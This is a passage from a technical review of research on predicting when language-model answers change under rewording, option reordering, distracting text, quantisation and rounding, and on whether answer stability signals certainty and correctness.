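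The last two columns of the table test the predictor on ReClor, a set of logic questions about short passages, without retraining it. For Qwen, the margin alone predicted failures better than the three inputs together. Replacing the ratio G with the second distance itself put the three inputs ahead again, but for Qwen the researchers tried this only after seeing the first result. Only 15 of Qwen's 604 rewrites and 14 of Gemma's 680 were failures, so none of these differences is reliable. The regression's probabilities did not transfer to ReClor, where it predicted an average failure rate of 10.0% for Qwen and the observed rate was 2.5%.

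### What a failure depends on

A predictor can work without measuring the cause of a failure. Hu and colleagues also changed hidden states directly, because the size of a displacement does not determine its effect on the output. Replacing the reworded question's layer-54 state at the last token with the state from the original question corrected 80.7% of 187 failures in Qwen. The remaining failures must depend partly on other token positions, which this edit does not change.

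In the direction swaps on MMLU, a borrowed direction corrected 75% of failures. The swaps also worked on ReClor, though only seven questions qualified. Directions from successful rewrites corrected five of the seven failures there. Directions from failed rewrites made two of seven correct answers wrong, compared with one wrong answer in 28 random trials.

A third experiment changed only what the attention part of layer 54 adds at the last token. On 250 new ReClor questions, restoring this contribution to its original value corrected 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random changes of the same size corrected none. Averaged over all rewordings, including the harmless ones, the same edit had no clear benefit. Some rewordings raise the margin of the correct answer, and restoring the original value also removes that gain.

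The answer-order test causes the most trouble for forecasting. Hu and colleagues rotated the options through four orders and kept the 189 questions that Qwen answered correctly in every order. Of the 538 rewrites of these questions, 32 failed in at least one order. Twenty-eight of those failed in exactly one order, and none failed in all four. Whether a reworded question fails therefore usually depends on both the particular wording and the order of the options.

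The internal correction was just as specific. It fixed 16 of 37 failures when computed for the current order, while directions borrowed from other questions with the same correct letter fixed 10 of 148. With a correction computed for the original order, Qwen chose the old letter in 24.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% without an edit, although that correction was also about five times as large.

### Written solutions to maths problems

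In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) got much weaker predictions on GSM8K. They made 677 pairs of problems by changing either the characters' names or the number format, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Three models wrote out solutions to both versions, always choosing the most likely token. A flip again means the original answer was right and the new one was wrong.

To follow the two runs through the layers, the researchers used the logit lens. It multiplies each layer's hidden state by W, as if it were the final hidden state, to get a provisional output distribution. They recorded the first layer at which the top tokens differ, and the JS divergence between the two distributions at every layer. From these they computed a Cascading Amplification Index (CAI), which is the share of later layers at which the divergence rises:

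CAI = (1 / (L - l_0)) × number of layers l from l_0 to L - 1 with JS_{l+1} > JS_l

where l_0 is the first layer with different top tokens and L is the last layer.

| Model | Flips, names | Flips, number format | Flips, all pairs | AUROC, first differing layer | AUROC, CAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 0.579 | 0.679 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 0.540 | 0.593 |
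| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0.605 | 0.560 |

Both predictors require running the model after the prompt or model has changed, so they can only be used for diagnosis. Even with that run, the best AUROC is only 0.679. In Mistral, the average JS divergence for flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that for stable pairs at layer 4, and 9.9 times at the last layer. CAI discards most of this difference because it ignores how large each rise is. Divergences of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 at three successive layers give a CAI of 1, while 0.01, 0.40 and 0.39 give 0.5. The paper reports no AUROC for the size of the divergence, which would have been the more natural predictor to try first.

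The Mistral flip rate for number formats is somewhat suspicious. A flip requires a correct original answer, so Mistral solved at least 63.1% of those originals and at most 36.9% of the versions with "5 dollars", which is a large drop for such a small edit. If the edit also changed how the model wrote its final answer, the software that extracts the number could have caused some of these flips. The paper describes no check for this.

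Hu and colleagues predicted failures much better than Han and colleagues, partly because of the task. The models Hu and colleagues tested answered with a single letter, and they measured the hidden state from which the model chose that letter. Han and colleagues measured at the position of the answer, but their models wrote out solutions, which can go wrong at any of a few hundred tokens.

The inputs also differ. The margin alone gave Hu and colleagues 0.869, and neither measure in the table includes it. The comparison groups probably differ too. Both studies count only changes from right to wrong, but Hu and colleagues first removed the questions that the model got wrong. Under the definition in *Fragile Reasoning*, a pair with a wrong original answer counts as "no flip", even if the second answer is a different wrong number. Such pairs would make flips harder to distinguish from non-flips.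 Model size may also matter, since one study used models with about 31 billion parameters and the other used models with 7 or 8 billion.

The answer format alone does not explain why the GSM8K answers flipped more often. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect of format. The researchers appended a single word, such as "banana" or an insult, to 900 questions and forced seven models to answer with one token. Random words lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 24.4% to 15.7% and GPT-5-nano's from 64.7% to 60.3%. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Answering freely seems to give a model some protection against a stray word, so the high flip rates on GSM8K must have another cause, such as weaker models or harder problems.

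### Forecasting from the prompt

A forecast from hidden states must be made before anyone runs the altered prompt. Mishra and colleagues tried to make such forecasts for their physics problems, which come in families of four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail. They call a family sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer is at least 0.5 nats lower in at least one version than in the first, which means the probability is lower by a factor of at least 1.65. Of 140 families, 70 were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B and 32 for Llama 3.1 8B.

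A model's answer doesn't always change within a sensitive family. The wrench problem's family counts as sensitive for both Llama and Qwen, but Llama gave the same wrong answer all four times, while Qwen gave 13.86, 6.84, 8 and 8 N·m. Another problem mentions the temperature of a wall and asks for a force, which should be 18 N. Setting the temperature to 18 °C lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 2.30 nats, but Qwen answered 6 N in every version.

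The researchers trained a linear probe on Qwen's hidden state at the last prompt token to predict which families are sensitive. Its AUROC was 0.760 at layer 18, the best of 28 layers. This probe used the average hidden state over all four versions, so its result isn't strictly a forecast. A probe that used a single version reached 0.747. A classifier given only the entropy of the next-token distribution, which the model already produces, reached 0.727. With 135 families, the gap between 0.727 and 0.760 is well within chance, so the hidden state has so far shown no clear advantage over entropy for forecasting sensitivity.

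The forecast also overlaps with difficulty. A probe trained only to predict whether Qwen's answer is correct ranked sensitive families with an AUROC of 0.766. The sensitivity probe still had an AUROC of 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that correctness explains, so it measures more than difficulty.

On 15 problem families written after training, the probe's AUROC was 0.667 for one type of irrelevant detail and 0.688 for the other. The AUROC was 0.820 when the two types were pooled, because the probe mostly gave one type higher scores than the other. The pooled figure therefore overstates how well the probe sorts problems of the same type. When the researchers held out a whole area of physics, such as mechanics, the result was statistically indistinguishable from training on shuffled labels.

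Some of this fragility comes from the question rather than the model. If sensitivity in Qwen and Llama were unrelated, about 16 of the 140 families would be sensitive in both, but 25 were. Hu and colleagues likewise found a moderate correlation of 0.44 between the questions that Qwen and Gemma failed on after rewording. Running one model can therefore give only a weak indication of which questions another model will be sensitive to.

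### Asking the model

The simplest way to predict whether a model's answer will change is to show it both prompts and ask, which requires no access to its internals. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) sampled several answers to an original prompt and several to an edited one, then compared the most common answer to each. They then asked the model in a separate conversation whether its answer would change.

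In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a GSM8K problem correctly with the answer 623. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Both models predicted that their answer would not change. In a coding example, the researchers added an instruction for Claude Opus 4.7 to introduce variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. The model used an explicit loop in two of five programs before the edit and in all five after it. It had predicted that it would "just assign dummy helper variables" and write no loops.

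Raw accuracy overstates how good such forecasts are. If only 5% of edits change the answer, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore report skill, the improvement over always predicting the most common outcome for that model. Skill was positive but limited overall, and several frontier models had lower skill on this task than smaller models.

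Training with reinforcement learning raised average skill across the benchmark's tasks. The researchers tested how the gains transferred between models and concluded that the gains don't consistently reflect introspection. A model may instead learn which kinds of edit tend to change language models' answers in general. That would be enough for forecasting, but it would not show that the model has special access to its own computation.

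### Distracting text as a stress test

Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, make the changed runs part of a confidence score. Their method works on questions with a fixed set of labels. After the model answers, it sees the question again with a distraction that favours each of the other labels in turn, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by a wrong label. With k distractions, original confidence P and distracted confidences P_1, ..., P_k, the method computes

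μ = (1/k) × sum of P_j over the runs in which the answer changed

δ = |P - average of all P_j|

λ = (1 - μ) / (δ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant such as 10^-10. It rescales λ to run from 0 to 10 and passes it through an S-shaped function with two parameters, fitted on 200 labelled answers. The result is a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the original confidence.

Suppose a model answers "contradiction" with confidence 0.9. It answers "entailment" with confidence 0.8 under one distraction and "contradiction" with confidence 0.7 under the other. Then μ is 0.4, δ is 0.15 and λ is 4.

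The formula is flawed because δ compares confidence in whatever answer the model gives, not confidence in the original answer. If both distractions change the answer and the model is again 0.9 confident each time, μ is 0.9 and δ is 0, so λ is about a billion. A model that keeps its answer both times with confidence 0.85 gets a λ of only 20.

Across six models and seven datasets, CaliDist reduced the average ECE from 23% to 7%. Much of this reduction comes from lowering inflated confidence scores for all answers. On one set of questions about scientific texts, Qwen3 8B had an ECE of 38.6% and a Brier score of 0.386. These values match only if nearly every confidence was close to 1, which means accuracy was about 61%. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.61 would lower the Brier score to 0.237. CaliDist scored 0.228, and the distractions contributed that small further improvement.

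AUROC isolates their contribution better. On four datasets with Qwen3 8B, it rose by 4 to 10 points, for example from 70.0% to 77.6% on a set of commonsense questions. The response to distraction therefore carries information about correctness, though measuring it requires one extra run for each alternative label. For GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, where confidence was expressed in words instead of log-probabilities, average ECE changed by at most about one or two points, and some variants made it slightly worse.

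Adding a distracting statement also tests something different from rewording the prompt. A statement attributed to Wikipedia is some evidence, so a model that gives it some weight isn't necessarily confused about the question.

### Compressed models

Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and can change the model's answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) showed that accuracy scores can miss these changes. Most quantisation methods kept accuracy within 1% of the original model's, but many individual answers flipped. Even with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 3% to 8% of answers flipped in 4-bit copies. The share of flips was closely correlated with the KL divergence between the original and the copy, which made KL a popular measure of how closely a copy matches the original.

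Felicio worked out how to convert a divergence into a number of flips. For small perturbations, margins change in proportion to the size of the perturbation but KL grows with its square, so the number of flips should follow the square root of KL. More precisely,

flip rate ≈ ½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average change in margin)

where the ½ is there because only half of the changes move towards the boundary. If 4% of tokens per nat of margin lie near zero and the average change is 0.5 nats, about 1% of tokens flip.

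Within one model and one collection of texts, the square-root rule worked well across nine kinds of perturbation. Across different models and texts, flip rates at the same KL differed by up to fourfold, mainly because the same average KL can be spread differently across tokens. Suppose one copy has a KL of 0.04 at every token, while another has 0.16 at a quarter of the tokens and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.04, but the average square root is 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the first should flip about twice as many tokens.

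Total variation avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to the perturbation at each token. Across 802 perturbed copies of 19 models, the median ratio of flip rate to average total variation was 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.03 means roughly 3% of the top tokens have changed. When Felicio compared pairs of copies from different models and texts, the less faithful copy had the lower KL in 10.8% of cases and the lower total variation in 1.3%.

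These are rates for a whole model. They say how many answers will change, not which ones, and not whether the changes are for the worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, split a copy's score on a test of N questions into two parts:

score of copy = score of original + V × (2f - 1) / N

V is the number of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and f is the share of those that the copy gets right. If ten results out of 100 change, the score rises by two points when six of the changes are improvements and falls by two points when four are.

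The researchers measured KL and test scores for 28 compressed copies of one Qwen model. Across all copies, a higher KL went with a lower score (a rank correlation of -0.72). Among the 17 copies closest to the original, the correlation was zero, partly because the researchers set the cut-off for this group at a point below which the correlation was not significant. Within this group, KL still had a correlation of 0.94 with V, so it tracked how many results changed. Its link to the direction of the changes was weak and depended on the test. On two of the tests, including MMLU, a higher KL still went with a lower score within this group.

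KL was hardly useful for single prompts. On programming problems, the average KL was only 8% to 22% higher on the problems that a copy failed than on those it passed. When exactly one of two copies solved a problem, that copy had the lower KL less than half the time.

The original margin does better at forecasting which answers will flip. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantisation as noise added to the margin. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an answer with margin m flips with probability

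Φ(-|m| / σ)

which is 16% at a margin of one σ, 2.3% at two and 0.13% at three. A researcher has to run the compressed copy on some questions to estimate σ, and can then forecast the rest from the original run. The paper tested this on reward models, which score responses instead of writing them, and compared the scores of two responses at a time. In all 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 88.9% of flips had a margin below two σ.

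The formula works less well for language models that act as judges. For a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of answers would flip, but 37.6% did. Some answers flipped despite margins of three to five σ, although normally distributed noise is almost never that large. A large margin is therefore good evidence that compression won't change an answer in some models, but weaker evidence in others.

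A second copy of a model could also reveal whether the first copy's answer is wrong. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, ran 8-bit and 6-bit copies of a small Qwen model on the same 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 6-bit copy changed 15.8% of the answers, but accuracy only went from 49.5% to 49.8%, so about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The paper also tests whether five measures of disagreement between copies of the model, including flips, KL and JS, can detect wrong answers. The best measure had an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit answer, which needs no second copy. Adding disagreement to standard confidence measures raised AUROC by only 0.009. With a 3-bit copy, JS had an AUROC of 0.410, meaning that errors were less likely where disagreement was higher. The 3-bit copy answered almost at random, and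 a random copy disagrees most with the better copy where the better copy's confidence is highest.

Running the 8-bit copy a second time with the options reordered predicted changed answers better than the 6-bit run did, with an AUROC of 0.732, but used about a third more memory traffic. The choice of perturbation matters more here than the choice of divergence measure.

### Numerical rounding

An answer can change even when the prompt and the weights stay the same. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on scheduling and batching. When the resulting rounding difference decides a near-tie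 between two tokens, the rest of the text may diverge.

The batching test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty showed that a forecaster needs almost nothing beyond the margin here. But only 4.4% of the predictions with margins below 0.05 flipped in that test, so a forecaster can use small margins to identify the tokens at risk but not to tell which of them will change in a given run.

Very small KL values can be unreliable because the software that computes them also introduces rounding error. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared running a model with stored results from earlier tokens to running the same model and recomputing everything. The standard KL function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, was off by more than 600% in 32-bit and in one 16-bit format. Computing KL directly from the logits gave an error below 0.05%. A researcher who finds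 a tiny KL between two runs should first check that it isn't rounding error from the KL function.

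## From stability to certainty and correctness: the argument and its objections

CCPS learns from labelled answers, so it can use perturbation measures without a theory of why they work. A theory matters when there are no labels to check against, for example with a new model or a new kind of question. Trust in a stable answer then depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The measures capture how easily the model's answer changes.
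2. An answer that resists artificial perturbations also tends to resist real changes, such as a reworded question.
3. A model whose answer resists change is certain of it.
4. A model that is certain is usually right.

If all four premises hold, a stable answer should usually be right. But each premise describes a tendency, and tendencies can't be chained together like strict implications. If a measure has a correlation of 0.7 with resistance to rewording, and resistance to rewording has a correlation of 0.7 with correctness, the correlation between the measure and correctness could be anything from -0.02 to 1. Testing a measure directly against correctness is therefore better evidence than supporting each step, but the steps help explain where the conclusion fails.

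### The Token Constraint Bound

The flip distance is the smallest step that changes the top token, so it satisfies the first premise by definition, at least for the direction tested. Other measures of stability may not satisfy it, and the clearest example is the Token Constraint Bound. Liu and colleagues introduced this bound in February 2026 to measure how far the final hidden state can move before the prediction changes significantly.

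A small step Δh changes the probability of token v by about p_v (w_v - μ) · Δh, where μ is the average row of W, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Squaring the length of each vector p_v (w_v - μ), adding them up and taking the square root gives the overall sensitivity of the distribution. The bound is a chosen tolerance ε divided by this sensitivity:

δ = ε / √(Σ_v p_v² |w_v - μ|²)

The tolerance is the largest acceptable L2 distance between the old and new probabilities. To a first approximation, any step shorter than δ keeps that distance within the tolerance.

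Liu and colleagues set ε to 1 in all their experiments. Since two sets of probabilities can be at most √2 apart, a tolerance of 1 allows one answer to replace another almost completely. In the three-token example, the bound is 2.54, but a step of 0.707 is enough to produce a tie. The bound is therefore not a safe radius, and Liu and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons.

Comparisons can also mislead, because the bound depends on how much the probabilities move and not on which token is most likely. The table shows four cases in which the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In the "almost tied" cases, the top token's logit is 0.001 above all the others.

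| Output distribution | Token Constraint Bound | Shortest distance to a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, 0.99 and 0.01 | 50.5 | 3.25 |
| Two tokens, 0.9 and 0.1 | 5.6 | 1.55 |
| Two tokens, almost tied | 2.0 | 0.0007 |
| 100 tokens, almost tied | 10.1 | 0.0007 |

The 100-token distribution has nearly twice the bound of the 0.9 answer, but its top token changes after a step about 2,000 times shorter. Each of its tokens has a probability of only 0.01, so even large relative changes in these probabilities barely affect the L2 distance.

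This happens with real prompts too. Liu and colleagues measured flatness as the effective number of tokens, 1 / Σ_v p_v², which is 1 when one token has all the probability and 100 when 100 tokens share it equally.

| Prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B | Correlation of bound with flatness | Correlation of bound with margin |
|---|---|---|
| 309 varied prompts | 0.95 | -0.40 |
| 360 prompts modified to make the model confident | 0.08 | 0.62 |

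Over varied prompts, a high bound mostly meant a flat distribution and tended to come with a small margin. Liu and colleagues reply that the bound follows flatness when the model is uncertain and the top token's lead when the model is confident. That describes the data well, but a reader can't tell which case applies without also knowing the entropy or the margin, and the margin is already a more direct sign that the answer may change.

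Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They placed 16 different prefixes before the same continuation and measured the bound at its first token. The bound rose almost linearly with a prefix's distance in meaning from a target prefix (R² = 0.91). Their main hypothesis was that good context makes the model's state more stable, which implies the opposite result. A likely explanation is that unsuitable prefixes flatten the output distribution, which raises the bound.

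The first premise therefore holds for some measures and fails for others. It is safest for the flip distance.

### From artificial perturbations to real changes

The second premise is plausible because the late hidden states determine much of the answer. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reworded question and replaced its hidden state at the last input token with the state from the original wording. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the target answer at a rate of 0.87, compared with 0.07 when the state came from a different question of the same kind. Around the middle of the network, the two rates were 0.38 and 0.36. Perturbing a late state therefore disturbs something the answer depends on. The margin, one of the two parts of the flip-distance formula, also helped to predict changed answers in the studies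 of rewording and compression.

Real changes don't move every hidden state equally far. Suppose one question has a flip distance of 5 and another has one of 10, so the second looks more stable. If a rewording moves the first state by 1 and the second by 20 in the relevant direction, only the second answer changes. CCPS can't detect this, because it moves every state by the same five distances.

One solution is to measure how far real rewordings move the hidden state. Shi and colleagues did this in 16 models from four families, using 4,411 items, each a fact (such as a writer's native language) or a maths problem. They wrote 76,766 queries in all, varying the phrasing, format, context or language but keeping the correct answer the same.

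Their main measure, latent state stability, uses the hidden states just before the model starts to answer. It is computed in four steps:

1. Average an item's hidden states over all queries of one type, such as paraphrases.
2. Remove the movement that this type of change causes in all items. To do this, fit a rotation, a rescaling and a shift on other items.
3. Divide the remaining distance from the original state by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind.
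4. Take the median over the types of change and average it over the last quarter of the layers. If the result is D, the stability is 1 / (1 + D).

A stability of 0.5 means that rewording a question moves its state as far as replacing it with a different question of the same kind typically would.

The second step removes most of the movement. In the models examined, 93.2% to 95.8% of the squared distance was common to all items, so the raw distance mostly reflects the type of rewording. The remainder carries information about the particular question. Adding it to a classifier that predicts changed answers raised the AUROC by 1.20 points. When Shi and colleagues used a map fitted for the wrong type of rewording, the gain was 0.11 points.

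They then took items that a model had answered correctly in the original wording and tested its accuracy under a type of change they had not used to compute stability. Qwen2.5-7B was 83.8% accurate on high-stability items and 66.3% accurate on low-stability ones, so resistance to some real changes does predict resistance to others.

However, much of that information was already available from the output. For Qwen2.5-7B, a baseline using only output features predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.715. Adding latent state stability raised it to 0.717. Adding a second measure, which records whether the distances between questions of the same kind keep their order, raised it further to 0.733. The second measure has one value for each group of questions, such as those about native languages, so part of its contribution may come from identifying easier groups. For Qwen2.5-3B, the two measures together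 raised the AUROC from 0.599 to 0.615.

These results concern real rewordings only. Testing the second premise directly would require measuring both the flip distance and the effect of rewording on the same questions. Shi and colleagues measured the effects of rewording, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured artificial perturbations.

### Whether resistance means certainty

Khanmohammadi and colleagues reason that if a model is truly confident, its choice of token should be stable under targeted perturbations. If so, an unstable answer is a sign of doubt. The argument also needs a stable answer to be a sign of confidence, but that doesn't follow, because something else could make the answer stable.

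The geometry of W is one such cause. An answer with a probability of 60% and a single rival has a flip distance of 4.05 if the two tokens' rows are 0.1 apart, while an answer with a probability of 95%, also with a single rival, has a flip distance of 1.47 if the rows are 2 apart. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model asked for a common pet gives "Dog" a probability of 0.5 and "Ant" 0.3. If the rows for these two words are close together, the model's uncertainty between them can be stable.

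A trained habit is another possible cause. If a model learned in training to choose option C whenever it can't work out a question, that choice could have a large margin and survive both noise and rewording, even though the model has no knowledge of the subject. Repetition may have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat the word "banana" five times and then stop, and tracked the bound as it kept generating. They interpret a high, steady bound late in the output as a sign that the model is stuck in a loop.

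Even the half that Khanmohammadi and colleagues support has exceptions, because an answer often has several good phrasings. In the logic problem about football players, the opening word "At" had a low probability and a small margin, but the likely alternatives led to the same answer. This effect is called surface form competition.

The usual remedy is to measure uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens. Semantic entropy does this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy of the groups. It is zero when every answer has the same meaning, whatever the wording. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problem by asking for a single letter. But neither remedy helps with a trained habit, since a model that always chooses C has a semantic entropy of zero.

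A defender of the argument could reply that "certain" means only that the model reliably gives the same answer. The third premise is then almost true by definition. But the word must have the same meaning in the fourth premise, which then becomes the claim that an answer the model reliably gives is usually right, even if it comes from a habit. If "certain" instead means that the model has good grounds for its answer, the fourth premise is more plausible, but stability no longer shows that the model is certain. The argument seems stronger than it is if the meaning changes between premises.

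*HACK* (2025) separates certainty from knowledge for a related reason. Earlier studies found that models' false statements tend to come with low certainty, but *HACK* argues that these studies may confuse certainty with knowledge, since a model can be certain of a wrong answer because it lacks the right information. The paper focuses on a more worrying case, where a model has the right information but still gives a wrong answer with high certainty.

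### Stable wrong answers

Two results support the fourth premise. CCPS ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 77.1% to 83.3% on MMLU after training on other datasets. In the finance test by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, only about 6% of steady answers were wrong.

The most striking counterexample is the problem about Felix and his trees. Liu and colleagues' full set of prompts shows that the error persisted through many attempts to fix it. Every prompt except the first includes the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week.

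| Prompt | Accuracy | Margin | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra examples, no remark | 100% | 3.25 | 8.20 |
| Algebra examples | 0% | 5.23 | 46.97 |
| Algebra examples, "think step by step" | 0% | 2.09 | 10.95 |
| Algebra examples, role of "a brilliant mathematician" | 0% | 5.98 | 62.14 |
| Algebra examples, instruction to set up equations | 0% | 3.62 | 10.38 |
| Algebra examples, instruction to use formal language | 0% | 5.32 | 58.28 |
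| Near-identical solved example, instruction to set up equations | 0% | 5.55 | 103.87 |
| No examples, instruction to set up equations | 0% | 11.29 | 49,450 |

All seven prompts that failed had a higher bound than the one that worked. But this is one problem given to one model, and all seven failures involve the same remark. The case proves that a stable answer can be wrong but gives no estimate of how often that happens.

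The size of the increase is also misleading, because for confident predictions the bound grows roughly exponentially with the margin, while the flip distance grows in proportion to it. From the first row of the table to the last, the bound rises by a factor of about 6,000 and the margin by a factor of 3.5. The flip distance also rises by a factor of 3.5 if the relevant rows of W are equally far apart in both cases.

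Liu and colleagues also give averages for groups of questions in a table they call illustrative. The average bound was 1,983 for MMLU questions with 40% accuracy and 771.5 for those with 90% accuracy. This would be strong evidence against the fourth premise, but the table's figures can't all be correct. The 40% group's average margin of 1.5 implies an average effective number of tokens of at least 1.4, but the table gives 1.01.

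Better evidence comes from *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), which examines self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time it samples a response. Inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became more so. Suppose a small model gives stable wrong answers to 10% of questions and unstable ones to 20%, while a larger model gives 10% and 5%. The larger model makes half as many errors, but the stable share has grown from one third to two thirds, so a method that looks for instability would miss a larger share of the larger model's errors. The paper also tested four types of error detector, and all of them had significant difficulty with self-consistent errors.

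A model can give a stable wrong answer even when it has the right information. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studies wrong answers to questions that the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. For Llama and Gemma models, a substantial share of these answers had high probability and low semantic entropy. Even the best cut-off for separating wrong answers from right ones left many errors on the confident side. *HACK* found that these errors form a consistent subset, so they are not just noise.

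The natural reply is that the premise includes the word "usually", so it allows exceptions. But whether stable answers are usually right depends on how often the model is right overall. Suppose 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers are stable.

| Model's overall accuracy | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Share of stable answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 8% | 90% |
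| 30% | 27% | 28% | 49% |

Stability separates right from wrong answers equally well in both rows, as measured by AUROC. But on the harder questions, a stable answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A stability score therefore needs recalibrating whenever overall accuracy changes.

The problem is worse when comparing different models, because a more stable model can be less accurate. Shi and colleagues found that Gemma-3-1B answered only 2.2% of their maths queries correctly but had an average latent state stability of 0.684 on them, while Qwen2.5-32B answered 75.6% correctly with a stability of 0.565. Larger models within a family weren't reliably more stable. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had higher average accuracy over facts and maths than the 14-billion version (81.1% against 78.4%) but lower stability (0.480 against 0.545).

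The timing of the measurement may explain part of this. Shi and colleagues record the hidden state before the model writes its first word, and a maths solution may need hundreds of words. A small model could represent a problem the same way every time and still be unable to solve it. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may have a stable representation of a false fact, so they recommend reporting stability alongside accuracy.

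### Stability as a sign of an easy question

Another possible explanation for the link between stability and correctness is that easy questions tend to get answers that are both stable and right. Bao and colleagues investigated this in November 2026 with 500 problems from each of two collections of competition maths, E2H-AMC and HARP. They defined a problem's difficulty for a given model as the share of seven other models that got it wrong. This is a rough measure, whose correlation with human difficulty ratings was 0.535 on E2H-AMC and 0.354 on HARP.

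Inconsistency here is the share of answer pairs that disagree when a model answers seven altered versions of a problem. The table compares the rank correlations of inconsistency and other signals with difficulty.

| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Correctly answered problems, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across altered versions | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 |
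| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 |
| Average token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 |

Inconsistency correlated with difficulty even among problems the model answered correctly, so it carries information beyond whether the answer is right. Among problems the model answered wrongly, the correlation was only 0.179. Solution length was about as good an indicator of difficulty as inconsistency, and it requires no extra runs. Outside maths, inconsistency correlated positively with difficulty in all nine combinations of model and task, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.48.

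If stability mainly reflects difficulty, it will seem to predict correctness well on any test that mixes easy and hard questions. It will be less useful for finding mistakes on easy questions, where a wrong answer may be as stable as a right one. Comparing right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions would show how much stability helps predict correctness beyond difficulty alone.

A score that only measures difficulty can still be useful, for example for deciding which questions to send to a stronger model. But the questions with the least stable answers aren't necessarily the best ones to send. On the hardest E2H-AMC problems, GPT-5.4 scored 33 percentage points higher than the average of two small models. It led by 46 points on the next hardest group and trailed by 6 on the easiest. Bao and colleagues therefore sent only problems with intermediate consistency to a stronger model.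 In four tests, this raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.4 points over the best alternative rule, a mostly small gain.

One of their examples also shows that it matters which answers are compared. The problem gives √(x+2) = 2 and asks for (x+2)². Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option for the original wording but the right one for all seven altered versions. The inconsistency measure compares the answers to the altered versions only with each other, so it was zero, the best possible score, even though none of the seven answers agreed with the original one. A confidence score for the original answer should instead count how many of the answers to the altered versions agree with it.

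### The information limit

A more general objection applies to every measure computed at the output layer, including the margin, the flip distance, the Token Constraint Bound and all the features of CCPS. Each is a function of the final hidden state h, the chosen token t and the fixed matrix W. Call the whole set of features F(h, t). A classifier g that uses these features produces the score

g(F(h, t))

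which is itself a function of h and t. Any score that can be computed from the features can therefore also be computed from h and t directly. The best possible classifier that uses h and t must be at least as good as the best one that uses the features, whatever the metric. In terms of information,

I(correctness; F(h, t)) ≤ I(correctness; h, t)

where I is mutual information. This is the data processing inequality again. If the software always picks the top token, t adds nothing, because h and W already determine it. For a longer answer, the same limit applies to the hidden states and tokens at all positions. Perturbing h in random directions doesn't help, because the random numbers contain no information about the question.

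Two answers with the same h and t must therefore get the same score, even if one is right and the other is wrong. For example, suppose a model's training data ended before an election, and someone asks it who the president is. The hidden state is the same whether or not the president has since lost, so no perturbation of that state can show that the answer is out of date. In a related caveat, Khanmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that any method that examines hidden states may be limited if those states don't systematically encode how certain the model is.

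Methods that add other computations can go beyond this limit. Rewording the question or perturbing an earlier layer produces new hidden states, and a second model has different training and weights. *Too Consistent to Detect* uses a second model because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Adding the second model's hidden states to the detector made it significantly better at finding these errors in three model families.

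The best reply to the information limit is that it concerns what a classifier could learn in principle, whereas real classifiers learn from a limited number of examples. The final hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. To compute the margin from them, a classifier would have to reproduce the output matrix and find the two largest logits. If an answer is usually right when the margin is above 2, a classifier that receives the margin needs to learn only that cut-off.

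The amount of training data also favours the compact features. CCPS had about 18,600 training questions for each answer format, which is fewer than five for each of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state but about 250 for each of the 75 features. A scorer can therefore do better with the features than with the hidden state, even though the features contain less information.

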